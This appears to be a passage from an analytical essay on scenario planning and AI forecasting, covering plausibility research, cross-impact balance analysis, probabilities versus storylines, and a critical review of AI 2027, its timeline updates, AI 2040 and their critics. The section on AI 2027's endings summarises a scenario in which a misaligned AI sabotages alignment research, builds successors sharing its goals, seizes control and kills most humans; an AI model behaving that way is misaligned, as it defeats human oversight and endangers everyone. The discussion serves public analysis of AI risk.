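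The experiment took place during the coronavirus pandemic. One group considered further waves of the virus in the UK, and another considered the UK housing market. Participants received the current value of a variable, such as the number of deaths, and gave a high and a low future value. Depending on the condition, they had to give extreme values that were still probable, extreme values that were still plausible, or values that would be surprising.

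The values people called plausible were not significantly more extreme than those they called probable, and a follow-up analysis showed that people understood the two words in similar ways. Asking for surprising values did produce more extreme answers. The lack of a significant difference does not prove that the words mean the same to everyone, and estimating a number is different from judging a political event. Still, the result is a problem for planners who rely on the word "plausible" to widen a range, and it suggests that many readers will take "four plausible scenarios" to mean four fairly likely ones.

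People may judge both plausibility and probability by what they already know. Derbyshire and colleagues cite research by Walton and others in which participants in scenario exercises judged plausibility by "what has gone on before". By that standard, a halt to AI training would seem less plausible than continued training, because training has continued so far.

A source's reputation may affect plausibility less than a claim's fit with existing knowledge does. In *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information*, an experiment on general factual claims, 34 participants rated claims that agreed with common knowledge 5.36 for plausibility on average, and claims that contradicted it 2.56. Attributing a claim to a more credible source raised the average rating only from 3.86 to 4.06. Participants rated claims that contradicted common knowledge as slightly less plausible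 when an expert backed them.

However, those participants could compare the claims with what they knew, which is much harder with a model of the world in 2030. *Exploring possible futures or reinforcing the status quo* (Braunreiter et al., 2023) found that energy executives often used only a few of the many scenarios available to them. Because energy models are complex, the executives relied partly on whether they knew the publisher and its style of reporting. AI scenarios are similarly hard for outsiders to check, which gives well-known institutions an advantage that has little to do with the quality of their evidence.

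The way planners construct a scenario may also affect how plausible it seems. In *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios*, Schmidt-Scheele (2020) draws on fields from the philosophy of science to linguistics to explain what makes scenarios plausible to users, and tests key hypotheses in an experiment. She also describes how people's assessments vary across scenario methods. Readers might therefore judge the same halt in AI development differently depending on whether it is presented in a story or in a table.

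### Cross-impact balance analysis

Consistency is easier to check systematically than the other kinds of plausibility. In 2006, Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, a researcher in Stuttgart, published a method for this called cross-impact balance analysis. The UK's filter tested only whether two outcomes could coexist, while this method also adds up how strongly each outcome encourages or discourages the others, so several weak influences can outweigh a strong one.

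The analysis has four steps:

1. Analysts choose the factors and list the possible states of each.
2. Experts score how each state of a factor affects each state of the others, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes).
3. For a given scenario, which contains one state of each factor, analysts add up the scores that every state receives from the chosen states of the other factors.
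4. They call the scenario consistent if, for every factor, the chosen state has a total at least as high as any alternative.

In symbols, let *z*ᵢ be the state that a scenario contains for factor *i*, and let *C*(*z*ᵢ, *s*) be the score for the effect of that state on state *s* of another factor. The total for *s* is:

*B*(*s*) = Σ *C*(*z*ᵢ, *s*), summed over every factor *i* except the one that *s* belongs to.

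The scenario is consistent if *B*(*z*ⱼ) ≥ *B*(*s*) for every factor *j* and every state *s* of that factor.

The following example has three factors: relations between the leading powers, their ability to inspect one another's data centres, and whether frontier training continues. **All the numbers are invented.** Each row shows how one state of a factor affects the states in the columns.

| | Rivalry | Cooperation | Weak inspection | Strong inspection | Training continues | Training halts |
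|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | – | – | +1 | −1 | +3 | −3 |
| Cooperation | – | – | −2 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Weak inspection | +1 | −1 | – | – | +2 | −2 |
| Strong inspection | −1 | +1 | – | – | −1 | +1 |
| Training continues | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Training halts | −2 | +2 | −2 | +2 | – | – |

To test a scenario with cooperation, strong inspection and a halt, an analyst adds up those three rows. Cooperation scores 1 + 2 = 3, against −3 for rivalry. Strong inspection scores 2 + 2 = 4, against −4 for weak inspection. The halt scores 1 + 1 = 2, against −2 for continued training. The scenario is consistent because each chosen state scores higher than its alternative.

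A scenario with rivalry, weak inspection and continued training is also consistent, because its states score 3, 1 and 5, while their alternatives score −3, −1 and −5. The other six combinations are inconsistent. For instance, if the powers cooperate and can inspect one another but training continues, a halt scores 2 and continued training −2, so by these scores the other two conditions would push such a world towards a halt.

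Suppose a second expert believes cooperation would make a halt less likely, because friendly countries have less to fear from one another's AI. She changes the effect of cooperation on a halt from +1 to −2, and its effect on continued training from −1 to +2. The halt's total falls to −2 + 1 = −1, while continued training rises to 2 − 1 = 1, so the halt scenario is no longer consistent. The only consistent future left is rivalry and continued training. A reader who saw only this result could easily think that future inevitable, even though a single opinion about how cooperating governments would behave ruled out the halt.

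The method lets critics find that opinion in the table and challenge it, whereas participants in an ordinary workshop might never write it down. But the totals are not probabilities, so the rivalry scenario is not more likely just because continued training scores 5 in it and the halt scores only 2 in the cooperative one. An inconsistent scenario may still be possible, since a world under pressure to change can last for years.

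Another limitation, noted by Abdelwahed and colleagues, is that the method produces an end state without the events that lead to it. In the example, rivalry and the halt are both stable, but the table does not show how the world could get from one to the other, which is what a government interested in a halt would most want to know.

The quality of the result also depends on who provides the scores. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, proposes having an AI model simulate the experts. The simulated experts agree on the factors, their states and their effects on one another, and a probabilistic version of the method then finds the consistent combinations of states. This would save a lot of time. But if one model plays all the experts, they may share its assumptions, and their agreement would be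 weak evidence that the scores are right.

Other planners judge consistency separately from plausibility. ARCUS, a US consortium for Arctic research, describes a method in which each factor has two to five possible outcomes. Participants score how plausible each outcome is compared with the others for the same factor, and separately score how well pairs of outcomes fit together. A halt could then score low on plausibility and high on consistency, and readers would see both scores.

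### What the IPCC scenarios left out

The best-known use of this method to test intuitively chosen scenarios concerns climate change. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN scientific body, published a set of emissions scenarios based on four storylines. The storylines differed in whether the world became more integrated or more regional, and in whether it put economic growth or the environment first.

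Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, applied cross-impact balance analysis to the IPCC's four storylines. They generated a very large number of combinations of the underlying assumptions and ranked them by internal consistency. They found that the four storylines varied widely in consistency and that the set underrepresented consistent futures in which economies develop in a highly carbon-intensive way.

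This is good evidence that specialists can miss consistent futures when they choose scenarios by discussion and judgement. The specialists also gave prominence to less consistent storylines. The omission need not have been deliberate, because four storylines that differ along two well-chosen axes can look varied even when a whole class of futures is missing.

The study covers only one set of scenarios, though, and its ranking depends on judgements about how the factors affect one another. It shows that the reasons for including the published storylines also applied to a carbon-intensive future, but not that such a future was likely. Planners may similarly leave a future out of a set of AI scenarios because they never thought to test it, even though it would have passed every test they would have applied.

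### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

The UK, the OECD and the Centre for Future Generations all published scenarios without probabilities. Morgan and Keith (2008), in *Improving the way we think about projecting future emissions of greenhouse gases*, argue against this practice. They say that decision-makers need to know how likely the outcomes are, and that if experts do not provide probabilities, less informed users will supply their own. They also argue that a few detailed storylines make readers overconfident, because readers stop thinking about other routes to the same outcome.

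Leaving out probabilities can mislead officials, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a retraining programme costs £1 billion and would save £10 billion if AI rapidly displaced workers, but nothing otherwise. Its expected saving exceeds its cost only if the chance of rapid displacement is above 10 per cent. An official who sees this outcome in one of five scenarios might assume a 20 per cent chance and approve the programme. If the experts privately thought the chance was 2 per cent, the expected saving would be just £200 million.

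Probabilities make more sense for ranges of outcomes than for whole scenarios. A scenario with enough exact details has almost no chance of coming true in every one of them, even if its general outline is likely. An OECD forecaster could estimate the chance that in 2030 AI completes software tasks of between 2 and 24 days, the figures in the Progress Slows and Progress Continues scenarios, without estimating the chance of either one as a whole.

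Planners in the Shell tradition think probabilities defeat the purpose of scenarios. If managers see 60 per cent next to one future, they are likely to plan for it and forget the rest. Derbyshire and colleagues add that anyone assigning probabilities must first list all the possibilities, whereas surprises come from what is missing from the list. Analysts can add a category called "other", but nobody can tell from it what to prepare for.

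Stating a probability as a number can also imply more knowledge than anyone has. A low probability for a halt might come from long experience of similar negotiations or from a guess, and the figure would look the same. Derbyshire and colleagues note that current approaches to risk assessment therefore require analysts to report the strength of the knowledge behind a probability.

The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it for a more practical reason. It wanted policymakers to concentrate on the decisions that could lead to each outcome. This argument is strongest when readers control the outcome. If ministers in Washington and Beijing read that a halt has a 5 per cent chance, they may decide not to try for one, even though the estimate was largely a guess about what they would do.

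But planners who leave out the numbers still make judgements of likelihood. Shell's planners dropped their optimistic scenarios because they were almost certain the oil disruption would come. The experiment by Derbyshire and colleagues suggests that readers will take "plausible" to mean something close to "probable". Without a stated probability, readers cannot tell how far their impression differs from the planners' view.

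Some researchers have looked for alternatives to probability. *Optimizing climate change communication* points out that people can find two rival explanations plausible at once, such as an asteroid and a change in climate as the cause of the dinosaurs' extinction. Ha-Duong (2006), in *Scenarios, probability and possible futures*, introduces a mathematical theory of possibility that allows for this. Each future gets a degree of possibility between 0 and 1, and the degrees do not have to add up to 1. For two futures A and B:

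Possibility(A or B) = the larger of Possibility(A) and Possibility(B)

If two futures cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. Under possibility theory, a halt to training and continued training could both score 1, and adding a third future would not require lowering either score. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, finds similar support for plausibility in the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who asked how surprised a person would be if something happened. These approaches suit people who are unsure whether their list of futures is complete, but they are less helpful to an official who has £1 billion to spend and must compare futures that all score 1.

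*Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (Ramírez and Selin, 2014) rejects the idea that planners must choose between plausibility and probability. Forecasters can use measurements and trends to estimate how capable AI will become if governments do not intervene, but they have much less evidence for estimating whether governments will agree to halt its development. An AI scenario exercise could therefore combine the two approaches by giving probabilities for ranges of capability, stating the policy assumptions behind them, and describing a halt as a separate choice.

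### The OECD's reasoning

In a short chapter of the OECD paper, Hobbs and colleagues discuss which AI futures are plausible. They justify keeping every scenario and variant partly by citing the views of the nine experts they interviewed.

The experts did not all accept the same range. Some considered superintelligence by 2030 plausible, and some considered a complete halt in progress plausible, but the chapter does not say how many held either view. The published range therefore seems to include any future that at least some of the experts took seriously. Requiring most of them to agree might have removed one or both ends. The more inclusive rule is a sensible precaution when experts disagree this much, but it does not mean that each expert endorsed the full range.

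Hobbs and colleagues say it is difficult to assign likelihoods because so little is known about what drives AI progress. The experts had low confidence in their own predictions, partly because there could be developments nobody has thought of yet. One reply, based on Morgan and Keith's argument, is that people can express low confidence by spreading probability widely. Readers would have learned more from even a rough spread than from the chapter's statement that the experts' expectations matched the two middle scenarios.

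The chapter also warns that the scenarios do not cover every plausible future, and that the same developments could arrive at different times. Some of the experts who expected slow progress until 2030 still thought AI would reach the level described in the Progress Accelerates scenario, but in a later decade. Someone who calls that scenario implausible may therefore disagree only with its timing.

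The range also reflects the questions the experts answered. Hobbs and colleagues asked these technical specialists eight questions about what AI would be able to do, how much human involvement it would need and what evidence supported their views. None was about whether governments would restrict AI, so the absence of a separate scenario for an international halt does not mean that the experts considered one and found it implausible.

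## AI scenarios that follow one storyline in detail

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) focuses almost entirely on one future, whereas the UK and OECD analysts considered several. The story begins with the clumsy AI assistants of mid-2025 and follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, until it develops superintelligence, defined as AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The story has two endings, and in the one its authors considered more likely, AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

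Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project to produce *AI 2027*. In 2021 he had published a shorter scenario about the years up to 2026, which proved accurate enough to win him readers. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, lists some of the earlier scenario's errors in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. For example, Kokotajlo expected American limits on chip exports in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022, and he expected a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen.

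### How the authors wrote AI 2027

Kokotajlo's team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the next, and so on to an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started over. They drew on extrapolated trends, about 25 tabletop exercises (a kind of wargame) and comments from over 100 people. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending. Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging.

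Writing the scenario forward in time shows readers how the world gets from one state to the next, which a table of combined factors does not. But each event chosen narrows the range of futures, because it excludes every story in which something else happens.

Eli Lifland, one of AI 2027's three full-time authors, said in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. On the big questions, such as how governments would get involved and whether AI would end up with goals its developers did not intend, they wrote what they thought most likely. They filled in the smaller details knowing that each was probably wrong. Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent probability to the specific goals that AI has in the story.

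Choosing the most likely event every time would have made the story too calm. Lifland gives the example of some "super crazy" event with a 3 per cent chance of happening in any month. The best guess for each month is that it won't happen, but the chance of avoiding it for all 30 months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027 is only about 40 per cent (0.97³⁰). The team therefore tried to include some surprises, and Lifland thinks they probably included too few.

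AI 2027 came with supplementary numerical forecasts. Its team finished the one on computing power early and used it in the story. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding and how fast it would improve afterwards came later. They affected the spacing of some milestones, but Lifland says they mainly explained the team's reasoning, partly because moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken so much work. The story and the timelines forecast are therefore not two separate reasons to expect superhuman AI in 2027.

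### What the two endings share

Both endings follow from the same events. By 2027 OpenBrain's AI is doing much of the research that improves AI. China has stolen a copy of the company's model and is only a few months behind. The US government is working closely with OpenBrain. Staff then notice signs that the AI is sabotaging research on alignment, the attempt to give AI the goals its developers intend. Someone resigns and leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*. A committee of people from the government and the company votes on whether to keep racing or slow down.

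If the committee keeps racing, the misaligned AI builds successors that share its goals. By 2030 it controls practically everything, and it kills almost all humans with a biological weapon. If the committee slows down, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of developing AI. The new method works, although the company has only a few months to check it.

After that, the two endings have much in common. In both, superintelligence arrives soon, the US and China make a deal, and China's AI is misaligned. The endings differ on whether humanity survives, but hardly at all on what technology it builds or how quickly. According to Alexander's launch post, even a well-aligned AI would by default leave power with a small group of technology oligarchs and American officials.

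Lifland says he and his co-authors worked for a while on a slower ending that would turn out well even if two or three months were not enough to solve alignment, but they had trouble finding geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. They published the shorter slowdown partly to show what success might look like, and also because they worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. The second ending shows that they did not consider extinction certain, but readers could still conclude that superintelligence is certain, because it arrives in both endings.

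### The most likely year and the median year

The year in the title confused many readers. A forecaster's most likely year is the single year with the highest probability. The median year is the one by which the total probability reaches 50 per cent. For AI the median is often later, because a milestone can't arrive much earlier than expected but could arrive decades late. The following numbers are invented:

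| Year of arrival | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031–2040 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 8% | 20% | 16% | 12% | 9% | 25% | 10% |
| Running total | 8% | 28% | 44% | 56% | 65% | 90% | 100% |

Here the most likely year is 2027 and the median is 2029. Someone with these beliefs could honestly set a story in 2027 while thinking the milestone had a 72 per cent chance of coming later.

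Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began writing. By publication it had moved to 2028, and the other authors' medians ranged from later in the 2020s to the early 2030s. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and, Alexander admitted, "because it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five futures would be slower.

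Alexander's own forecast covers a wide range of dates. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. He puts the chance of it at 25 per cent by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045.

The confusion peaked after the authors released a new forecasting model in December 2025. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian article relaying a *Guardian* report, contrasted 2027 with a new estimate in the early 2030s for when AI could code autonomously. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described Kokotajlo and his collaborators as "backpedaling". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that such articles contained "substantial errors".

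The comparison is misleading because the old figure is a most likely year and the new one is a median. With the invented numbers above, a journalist could report a two-year delay even though the forecaster had not changed any probabilities. The authors also disagreed. The model's website showed Lifland's settings by default until the team switched to Kokotajlo's to reduce confusion, and Kokotajlo still expected full coding automation by about 2029.

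But the journalists had noticed a real change. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the team's previous model had. Kokotajlo wrote at the time that things seemed to be going somewhat more slowly than in *AI 2027*.

### The probability of a chain of events

Even a story made entirely of likely steps can be unlikely as a whole. To find its probability, multiply the probability of each step, assuming that all the earlier steps have happened:

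P(A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". If a story has ten steps and each has a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole story is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. At 0.8 per step, it is about 0.11. Readers tend not to notice this drop, and may even think a detailed story is more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. This error is called the conjunction fallacy.

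Critics can also underestimate the probability of a storyline by treating its events as independent. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that China steals a leading American model, and that the chance of an all-out race is 50 per cent overall but 90 per cent after a theft. The chance of a theft followed by a race is then 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Someone who multiplied the two overall chances would get only 0.20.

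The number of steps is also partly arbitrary. A critic could count the committee's vote as one step or as three: the evidence leaks, the committee meets, and the members choose to race. Splitting a step doesn't change the result if the critic estimates each part properly, because the probabilities of the parts multiply to the probability of the original step. But a critic who gives every step 0.8 out of habit can make any story look improbable by dividing it into enough steps.

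### Adding up several routes

Kokotajlo never expected every detail of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* to come true, but in the launch note he hoped that the story would "rhyme with reality". Lifland makes a stronger claim about its race ending. He considers disaster "overdetermined" once everyone relies on misaligned AI to run everything, so it hardly matters whether the AI uses a biological weapon or something else.

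This reply is sound if there are enough other routes to the same outcome. A reader can test it by listing routes that cannot happen together and adding their probabilities. The table below does this with invented numbers and assumes that AI has already automated AI research. In each row, the first number is the chance of a theft or no theft, the second is the chance that the company then races or slows down, and the third is the chance that humans lose control as a result.

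| Route | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China steals the model and the company races | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 | 0.140 |
| China steals the model and the company slows down | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.024 |
| No theft, but the company races anyway | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.150 |
| No theft, and the company slows down | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.060 |
| Any of these | | 0.374 |

The first row, which resembles the race ending, has a probability of only 14 per cent. Adding a leaked memo, a particular weapon and exact dates could easily lower that to below 1 per cent. The chance that humans lose control by some route would still be 37 per cent, so on these numbers the authors are right that the details don't matter.

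However, every route depends on AI automating AI research. If the chance of that is 30 per cent, the total drops from 37 to 11 per cent, and adding more such routes could never raise it above 30. The estimates for all the routes also rest on the same judgement about how hard alignment is. If alignment were so easy that every number in the third position was ten times smaller, the total would fall from 37 to under 4 per cent, even if automated research were guaranteed.

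The best way to attack or defend *AI 2027* is therefore to examine the few steps its argument depends on. A commenter on Interconnects, an AI newsletter, reduced the core argument to roughly two steps, neither of which involves the theft, the memo or the vote. First, there is at least a 20 per cent chance that companies are on track to fully automate research engineering within a few years. Second, from there, even unassisted humans would need only a moderate number of years, perhaps five, to build AI that automates all AI research.

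### How the predictions for 2025 turned out

A story with dates is useful because people can check its predictions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was moving at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario. At that rate, a year of the story would take about 18 months. They judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on schedule, including that AI agents would be impressive but struggle to gain widespread use.

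The numerical results were mixed:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, they expected the best score to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5 per cent.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they predicted.
- OpenAI's valuation was $500 billion in October 2025. In the story, a company reached that value in June.
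- They had overestimated how much AI was speeding up software research, partly because they had set the starting point too high.

The last of these matters most, because a takeoff depends on AI speeding up research. A critic quoted on Second Thoughts, another newsletter, pointed out that by the authors' own estimate this speed-up was only 17 per cent of what they had predicted. The critic argued that the overall grade of 65 per cent mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. A reply there noted that leading AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction, though revenue is better evidence that customers find AI useful than that AI speeds up research.

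The authors later raised the overall figure to about 75 per cent, and by August 2026 to between 70 and 90 per cent. This is a respectable record for such specific predictions. Still, the disputed part of the story comes after the 2025 chapters, which mostly describe AI getting steadily better. Someone who expected progress to level off in 2028 could have written much the same chapters.

### From the early 2030s back to 2027

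Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier three times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cited faster growth in METR's time horizons and the impressive performance of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added forecasting methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. The largest shift came on 10 November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) announced that it "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

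These forecasts concern two different milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. With a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is more advanced, a company would rather rely solely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | When the forecasters expected it |
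|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Full coding automation | Kokotajlo's median: 2029; Lifland's: early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median: November 2027; Halstead's: January 2029; Lifland's: January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All the authors: probably during 2027 |

The medians don't show how uncertain the forecasts are. In August, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10 per cent chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10 per cent chance of arriving after October 2070.

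A simple version of the August method shows why small disagreements about the present matter so much. It starts from the factor by which AI speeds up programmers today. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2, and he thought the factor would be about 20 when the Automated Coder arrived. He assumed that the gain, meaning the factor minus 1, would double every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That is about 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028.

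The present factor is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees put it at about 4 in an internal survey, while METR estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study but thought this was too low. The same calculation gives September 2027 if the true factor is 4 and May 2029 if it is 1.2.

The November forecast depended heavily on one new piece of evidence. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent.

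They then tried several ways of forecasting the Superhuman AI Researcher. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate, gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027, and workers' own reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the team's main model that matched the 1.7 figure gave a median of February 2027. All the authors concluded the milestone would probably arrive in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Lifland as saying his median had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

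The forecast is conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown", but it gives no estimate of how likely companies or governments are to slow down. If they do, a later date would not prove the forecast wrong. The title omits this condition and sounds more certain than the rest of the post, which gives only a 35 to 65 per cent chance that by the end of 2027 AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks.

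The authors also do not think the outcome is unavoidable. They call for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement, which would make no sense if nothing could stop AI from advancing. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even people in that community mostly expect the extreme risks to be a few years away and do not regard them as inevitable.

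There are good reasons to be cautious about the new date. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility, and advised against any plan that works only if it arrives then.

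### AI 2040 and the use of stories to test policy

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published another long scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. This time it called the story "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act decisively and delay it until 2040.

Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the proposal as an international deal that includes a "verified slowdown" by the US and China. Companies in several countries would keep improving AI, but slowly. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios that the transition would take perhaps a decade instead of a year. Governments would have more time to deal with job losses, concentrated power and the risk of losing control.

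The team uses stories like this to test policies as well as to promote them. Working out step by step what each side would do next can expose a problem that is hard to see in a general proposal. For instance, a treaty may sound sensible until the writer has to explain why neither country secretly breaks it. The team had this kind of difficulty with *AI 2027*, when they failed to write a convincing longer slowdown.

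The test is informal, because the same people choose the policy and decide how the world responds to it. If they can't write a convincing scenario, the cause may be the policy or the limits of their imagination. In 2025 the team found a long slowdown too hard to write realistically, but a year later they published a scenario in which one lasts ten years. They don't predict that it will happen, but they consider it "plausible enough to aim for". Failing to write a convincing story about a future is therefore poor evidence that it can't happen.

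*AI 2040* considerably widens the range of futures in *AI 2027* by describing at length what happens after governments choose to hold AI back, which neither the UK nor the OECD scenarios do. The outcome changes much less, since superintelligence still arrives in the end.

In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) accuses the *AI 2040* website's authors of arguing that some version of superintelligence is inevitable. He notes that the website also includes a Plan S, under which people would stop developing AI, but says that the authors dismiss this plan as unrealistic and describe it in only a few short paragraphs.

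Wennerberg's accusation is unfair if it means that nobody could prevent superintelligence, because the authors want governments to delay it and they included a plan for stopping. But Wennerberg has a point about how they divided their attention. They describe a ten-year slowdown in detail and only sketch a permanent shutdown, which would need much of the same international inspection for longer. This keeps readers from fairly judging which plan is more realistic, and they are likely to prefer the more detailed one.

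### The critics of AI 2027

*AI 2027* reached an unusually wide audience. Yoshua Bengio recommended it, while noting that nobody has a crystal ball. According to HotNews.ro, US Vice President JD Vance mentioned it in an interview in which he discussed the AI arms race with China. Such stories might encourage the race they warn about.

HotNews.ro also reports that Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of AI forecasts, dismissed the scenario as a work of fiction and its conclusions as science-fiction nonsense. AI 2027 itself calls predicting superhuman AI "an impossible task" and compares it to predicting how a third world war would go, but it argues that armies still learn from imagining wars and that specific predictions let everyone see later who was right. The 2025 results support the second point. Calling the scenario fiction doesn't identify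 which of its steps is wrong.

Malcolm Murray, an AI risk specialist quoted in the same article, thought that AI would need many more practical skills to cope with the complexity of the real world, and that "enormous inertia" would delay social change. This is a strong objection to the later chapters, in which robots build more robots and transform the economy within a few years. It is weaker against the claim that AI will first speed up AI research, because a software company can change its own working methods much faster than a country can rebuild its factories.

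The pseudonymous blogger titotal criticised the mathematics behind the original forecast. One version of the model assumed that each doubling of AI's time horizon would take 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings take 5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 50 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite by then whether it starts at one second or one day. Titotal objected that the authors had too little evidence for such a powerful assumption, and that a graph they had shared did not match their model.

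Lifland and Kokotajlo have acknowledged the error in the graph, and found that time horizons had grown at only 66 per cent of the pace of the mistaken curve but 104 per cent of the pace of a typical run of the model. On the larger objection, they conceded in August 2026 that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", including strong disagreement about the shape of the curve. They now prefer to use a measure of how much AI speeds up programmers, and were somewhat encouraged that three different methods gave similar dates. But these methods share the team's other assumptions about AI progress, and despite their agreement, what happened in November was far from what the model had predicted.

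The technology writer Ramez Naam challenges the new forecasts most directly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that METR's tests favour neat tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that the tasks AI can complete there are much shorter than the forecasts suggest. The length of the real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with an 80 per cent success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict.

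The authors' best answer is METR's finding that Anthropic is already progressing faster because of AI. But according to Mother Jones, METR measured that progress by scores on well-specified tests, the kind of evidence Naam distrusts. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because it has not released the detailed figures that OpenAI has. To settle the question, researchers would need to see how AI performs on Anthropic's ordinary research work, but the company redacted much of the evidence in METR's report that might show this.

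## How forecasting questions set the range of answers

A forecast depends on how its question is worded, although its number can make it seem less dependent on its author's choices than a scenario is. Asking when AGI will arrive leaves out the answer "never". The definition of AGI, the last date that counts and the assumptions that forecasters have to accept can narrow the range of answers further, sometimes by decades.

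The Forecasting Research Institute makes all of these choices when it surveys its panel of AI experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who answer new questions every month. The Institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters (people who have made unusually accurate forecasts in the past).

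### When AGI will arrive, if it does

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, and in which year this would happen if it did. The experts' median answers were 80 per cent and 2050, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In a heading, the Institute shortened this to "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", leaving out the condition that the year applies only if the event happens.

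Suppose one forecaster holds both views. Her chance of AGI by 2050 is:

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

She therefore thinks AGI will probably not arrive by 2050, so her unconditional median, which does not assume that AGI ever arrives, must be later. It falls at the point *q* in her conditional forecast where 0.80 × *q* = 0.50. This gives *q* = 0.625, or the 62.5th percentile. The panel's conditional forecast was 25 per cent by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. A straight line between the last two dates puts the 62.5th percentile in about 2057.

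The table below keeps those conditional dates and changes only the chance that AGI arrives before 2100:

| Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050 | Unconditional median |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 2050 |
| 90% | 45% | About 2053 |
| 80% | 40% | About 2057 |
| 70% | 35% | About 2063 |
| 50% | 25% | 2100 |

A sceptic who gives AGI only a 40 per cent chance of arriving this century has no median arrival date before 2100. But if asked to assume that it arrives by then, he could still give a median of 2050.

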